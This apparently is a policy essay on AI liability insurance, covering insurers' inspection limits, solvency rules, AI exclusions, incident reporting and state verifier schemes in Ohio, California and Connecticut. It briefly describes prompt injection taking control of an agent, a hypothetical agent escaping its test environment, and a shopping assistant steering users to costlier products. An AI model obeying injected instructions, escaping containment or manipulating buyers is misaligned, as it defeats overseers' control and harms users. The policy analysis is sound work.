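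Experience may not persuade insurers to take on much more risk. The American nuclear pool now passes less of its risk to reinsurers, which suggests it trusts its own judgment more. But its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has not grown substantially since 1957. Cover for AI catastrophes might also stay small, even if insurers became good at inspecting developers.

Insurers would gain more from inspections if they faced less competition, because they would keep more of the savings. Trout cites a study of housing insurance in Switzerland, where insurers with a local monopoly invested more in preventing losses. The AI insurance market is becoming more competitive, as start-ups and established insurers seek customers. Creating the compulsory, specialized insurer that Trout favours would therefore do more to prevent losses than ordinary market growth.

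Even with larger policies or a monopoly, an insurer would still have to find out which precautions work. It could require some fairly clear ones, such as better isolation for tests or defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of an AI agent. But Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI safe beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and red-teaming. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to pay for research, but it might have to cover several generations of models before that research produced an answer.

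Insurers may know less about their customers' AI risks than they think. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they only suggest that underwriters may be trusting assurances that many businesses could not honestly give.

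Insurance also works best when losses soon follow the mistakes that caused them. Companies exposed workers to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but many of the largest lawsuits came decades later, too late for higher premiums to prevent the exposure. An open-weight model could create a similar delay. Suppose a developer releases one in 2027 and a criminal uses a copy to cause harm in 2030. If the insurer sold claims-made cover and ended it in 2028, it would owe nothing, so it would have had little financial reason to question the release.

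Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with self-driving cars. Crashes are public and may be frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models of the risk. A fleet's insurer could compare software versions by crashes per million miles and charge more for those with higher rates.

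## What regulators still have to do

Insurers may learn to price some AI risks well, such as crashes by self-driving cars, but they would still depend on decisions that only a government can make. If developers must buy insurance, the government has to set the minimum amount, make sure the insurers can pay, and decide which losses they may exclude. Weil underestimates this work by arguing in AI Frontiers that a government could do it without expert knowledge of AI, because insurers would judge which models are safe.

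### Keeping insurers able to pay

A solvency regulator makes each insurer hold enough capital to survive a bad year. For car insurance, it can use decades of claims to estimate how bad a year might be, but AI claims could mislead it. In the earlier example of 1,000 policyholders who share a model, ten years of claims would almost certainly show no sign of the fault that could cost $100 million. To set a high enough capital requirement, the regulator would have to find out how many customers depend on the same model and judge whether it could fail for all of them at once, and both require knowledge of AI.

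The regulator has one advantage over the insurers, which is that it can combine their records. Ten insurers might each have a tolerable exposure to one model provider while all relying on the same reinsurer. If the regulator made them report which models their customers use, it could see their total exposure to that provider.

American regulators have not yet gone that far. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. According to CSIS, it covers insurers' own use of AI, not the AI risks they insure.

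### Deciding what insurers may exclude

State commissioners can refuse the AI exclusions that insurers request, but they have approved most of them. Approving all of them could leave many businesses without cover they need, while refusing all of them would force insurers to keep covering a risk they have not priced, and some might stop selling liability policies in the state.

A commissioner could instead reject only the broadest wording, such as Berkley's, which can remove cover for a burn from a badly wired heater because the heater has an AI thermostat. Or the state could allow an exclusion only if the insurer also offered AI cover at a separate price, much as federal law makes insurers offer terrorism cover. CSIS wants the commissioners' association to form a working group with federal agencies and recommend how broad exclusions should be, before insurers adopt a second set aimed at AI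 agents.

Regulators could also end silent cover by making every liability policy state whether it covers AI losses. An employer would then discover a gap when it bought the policy instead of when a job applicant sued. But an insurer that has to state its position on a risk it cannot price will probably exclude it, whereas under silent cover the employer can at least argue in court that the policy applies. The rule would therefore do less harm once more insurers sell affirmative cover.

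### Collecting reports of incidents

No single insurer sees enough AI failures to estimate how often they happen. CSIS proposes that companies voluntarily report routine incidents to an anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that a new law require them to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. The voluntary database would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of near-miss reports every year because the system removes their names and reporting gives them some protection from punishment.

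CSIS thinks NIST could start its database without legislation, but acknowledges that keeping reports out of court would take a statute. The Federal Aviation Administration can promise pilots leniency because it is the one that would punish them, but NIST has no control over lawsuits or state prosecutors. Until Congress passes such a statute, companies may hold back the reports that insurers most need.

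The database should remove the customer's name but keep the model's, because an insurer worried about accumulation needs to know which model failed. It should also record how much companies use each model, so that insurers can compare failure reports per task. If one agent generates 200 reports from 10 million tasks and another generates 50 from 1 million, the second has fewer reports but two and a half times as many per task.

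CSIS argues that companies can share reports of AI incidents more freely than reports of software flaws, because learning that a system invented a medical code does not help an attacker. This holds for ordinary errors, but a report explaining how an agent escaped its test environment could help attackers a great deal, so NIST would have to delay or restrict it.

Some governments have made incident reporting mandatory. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurance can regulate AI, also want regulators to make companies supply standardized incident data, according to CSIS. The Brussels think tank Bruegel has proposed a public registry for the European Union.

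### Sharing the results of secret tests

Government agencies can test in secret whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Trout and colleagues would let insurers see summary scores from these tests. Officials would have to decide which insurers receive a score and what happens if the developer disputes it. Even a summary could reveal too much, because outsiders might guess the result if a developer's premium doubled a week after a test. The insurers could not check the test themselves, so a mistake by the agency would affect every premium based on it.

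### What independent verification organizations would check

CSIS also wants governments to license independent verification organizations to check AI systems, so that insurers don't have to rely on a customer's own assurances. Ohio, California and Connecticut have taken up the idea, but they differ in how much legal protection they offer developers.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which is still a bill, sets out the process in detail. Suppose an organization wants to verify chatbots that give medical advice. It would send the state attorney general a plan that named the risk (advice that injures patients), defined an acceptable level of it, and explained how to measure the risk. The plan would also list the safeguards developers must have and describe how the organization would monitor a chatbot after release. If the attorney general found the plan adequate and the organization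 independent of the AI industry, the organization would get a licence for that risk only.

Developers could then choose whether to apply for verification. The verifier would have to withdraw its approval if a developer stopped cooperating or failed to correct a fault when told to. The verifier could adopt a better test as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change. This should let standards change faster than legislation could.

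If a verified chatbot injured a patient in a way the verifier was supposed to check for, the court would presume that the developer was not liable. To overcome this presumption, the patient would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. She would have to show that the developer caused the injury by, for example, acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or breaking one of the verifier's conditions. Carelessness that broke none of the conditions would not be enough.

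Such a presumption can lower an insurer's costs without making anyone safer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $200 million of injuries, an average of $2 million a year. If victims would normally win 80% of that in court, the insurer expects to pay $1.6 million a year. If the presumption reduces their share to 20%, the insurer expects to pay $400,000. An extra precaution that halves the chance of injury would save the insurer $800,000 a year without the presumption but only $200,000 with it. A developer would therefore have good reason to meet the verifier's requirements but much less reason to do more.

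Gillian Hadfield, an academic who developed the idea of licensed private regulators, testified for Ohio's House Bill 628, as did Fathom and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce (Ohio House of Representatives, *Technology and Innovation*). The bill had not left committee by the end of May 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*). The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects it to affect very few lawsuits in the near term.

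### California's law without a shield

California started with a similar bargain. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early draft as giving civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions, including one with a weaker shield, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature revised the bill and passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. In July, Weil had criticized the shield and written that the bill had failed that session.

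The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no liability shield. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can tell the jury about the audit, and the victim can reply that it missed the fault. The wording covers whether an audit took place, not what it found, so a victim might also use a damning audit against the developer.

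The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how it will designate verifiers. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No company has to hire a verifier.

A companion law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, regulates auditors more generally. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. Their reports must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose anything important that the auditor could not examine. An insurer could ask for this report before quoting a premium, and would learn far more from it than from a questionnaire. But if a developer ignored the advice, victims' lawyers could find the report, and that risk might discourage the developer from ordering a voluntary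 audit.

Connecticut is trying out verification in a temporary pilot. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) first considered a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department could approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with AI and data privacy laws. *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) repealed what appears to be that section of an earlier law. According to Fathom, the bill behind the new act contains its own voluntary pilot, in which verifiers assess products against safety standards set by the state. *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* (Pluribus News) reported that the pilot would last four years and let companies earn seals of approval.

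| | Connecticut | Ohio | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Law, as a pilot | Bill | Law, with criteria for verifiers due by 2028 |
| Who approves verifiers | Consumer protection department | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| What they check | Whether products meet the state's safety standards | Specific risks of injury or property damage named in the licence | Risks of an AI system, by methods the verifier proposes |
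| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |
| Value in court | Helps the company without fully shielding it, according to AI Frontiers | Presumption against liability | Evidence that a court may weigh |

None of these schemes would help much in the hiring case. Ohio's presumption covers only personal injury and property damage, and a verifier that approved the model before the faulty update might not notice the change until applicants had lost out on jobs.

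### When developers choose and pay their own verifiers

In voluntary schemes like these, the developer would normally choose the verifier and pay its fee. Weil compares this to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop around for the agency that would give them the most generous rating. California forbids verifiers from accepting a fee that depends on the result, but a verifier that fails a client still risks losing that client's business the next year.

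Suppose a verifier has five clients, each paying $2 million a year, and one client's model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. Failing the model could cost the verifier that client's $2 million. Ohio's bill is meant to make passing it risky too, by normally requiring the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved causes the kind of harm it was checking for. But if the verifier would then lose $10 million a year for five years, its expected loss from passing the model is $500,000, so it still gains by passing it.

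An insurer that covered the developer for $500 million would expect to lose $5 million on the same model, so it would want either a larger premium or a safer model. Weil would therefore have insurers replace the verifiers. Insurers could hire the same specialists or pay an outside firm, which would then answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. Underwriters Laboratories now charges manufacturers and is still reliable, which Weil attributes to buyers wanting safe products because faulty ones would hurt them. But an AI agent may harm a company that never bought or used it.

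Insurers compete for customers, and cyber insurers kept using weak questionnaires partly to avoid annoying them. Weil accepts that insurers check risks properly only under certain conditions, including compulsory cover, enough capital and customers who bear part of the loss. He also concedes that an insurer facing a catastrophe far larger than it could pay for has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

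Supporters of independent verifiers reply that the state can revoke the licences of verifiers that are too lenient. Weil doubts this, because a state with enough expertise to check verifiers' judgments would hardly need them. His objection is too strong, since repeating a sample of the tests takes fewer experts than testing every model. A state could also assign verifiers itself and pay them from a fee on developers, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. It would still need officials who could tell a good verifier from a bad one and withstand pressure from very large companies.

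A careless developer can avoid all these checks if they are voluntary. The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal officials. Weil suggests adding an insurance requirement to the bill. Federal legislation was still stalled in September, according to MLex (2026).

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In July 2023, for example, seven AI companies made commitments to the White House that included having outside experts test their models before release. A company that skipped the tests would not have broken any law. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to report incidents.

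### Whether insurers could replace lawmakers

The best argument for leaving safety standards to insurers is that legislatures are slow. CSIS notes that Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s into the 2020s but passed only narrow laws for particular sectors, and concludes that insurance was the only regulator that kept up with the technology. Europe's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems will now start only in December 2027 and August 2028. An insurer can rewrite its terms every year. Weil says it could reassess a developer sooner if the company began a new frontier training run or released a model's weights.

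But insurers' ability to change quickly does not guarantee that they will quickly learn what works. Their fastest response to AI has been to secure the right to exclude it from coverage. Cyber insurers never developed a proper way to verify customers' security, and CSIS warns that an AI insurance market that matured as slowly would not reach full size until 2046, far too late for the systems businesses are installing now.

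CSIS also raises the objection that insurers do not answer to voters and need not consider the public interest beyond their own losses. Suppose a medical chatbot would prevent 100 deaths a year in rural clinics but cause five. The insurer would pay for the five and earn nothing for the 100, so it might refuse to cover the chatbot or charge more than the clinics could afford. An elected government could decide that the chatbot was worth having and help pay for the cover. State insurance regulators generally don't tell insurers which risks to accept, so someone else would have to make that decision.

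CSIS replies that comprehensive federal rules have often been politically impossible, or obsolete by the time they passed. This is a good reason to prefer insurance to doing nothing, but a weaker reason to prefer it to rules that a legislature could pass.

Insurance might also make those rules less likely by letting lawmakers think someone else is handling the problem. Congress passed no comprehensive cybersecurity law in the decade after 2012, when American officials were counting on cyber insurers, but it had not passed one in the years before either, so insurance may have made no difference. The risk seems greater if a law rewards companies for private checks by limiting their liability, as Ohio's would, because the legislature would be weakening one safeguard in return for another.

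### Harms that nobody can claim for

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm only if it might have to pay for it. Some harm is too small for each victim to sue over. If a shopping assistant steers 10 million people towards products that cost them each $15 more than necessary, they lose $150 million in total, but hardly anyone would sue over $15. Unless lawyers could combine the cases, an insurer could ignore the whole loss.

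Other victims never find out that they were harmed. In the hiring case, older applicants eventually noticed what the software was doing, but if it had marked them down only slightly, each would probably have assumed that a better candidate got the job. A public agency could require tests for age bias without waiting for someone to complain.

Some people harmed by AI have no right to compensation even when they know what happened to them. A worker whose employer replaces her with an AI system usually has no claim against the developer. A fake video that changes an election result harms a whole country. The politician it shows might sue for defamation, but voters could not recover damages for the result. Insurers would not charge for these harms, even if they could predict them perfectly, because they would not have to pay claims for them.

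A loss can also be too large for victims to recover through claims. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Insurers in the earlier example could pay $50 billion, and $16 trillion is 320 times that. After such a catastrophe, the courts might also no longer be working.

A dangerous event may also cause no damage, and so lead to no insurance claim. For example, an agent might escape from its test environment and be shut down by an engineer before it reaches another company. The developer's insurer might not hear about the escape unless the policy required the developer to report it. A regulator with the power to demand reports and order repairs could act before another agent escaped by the same route.
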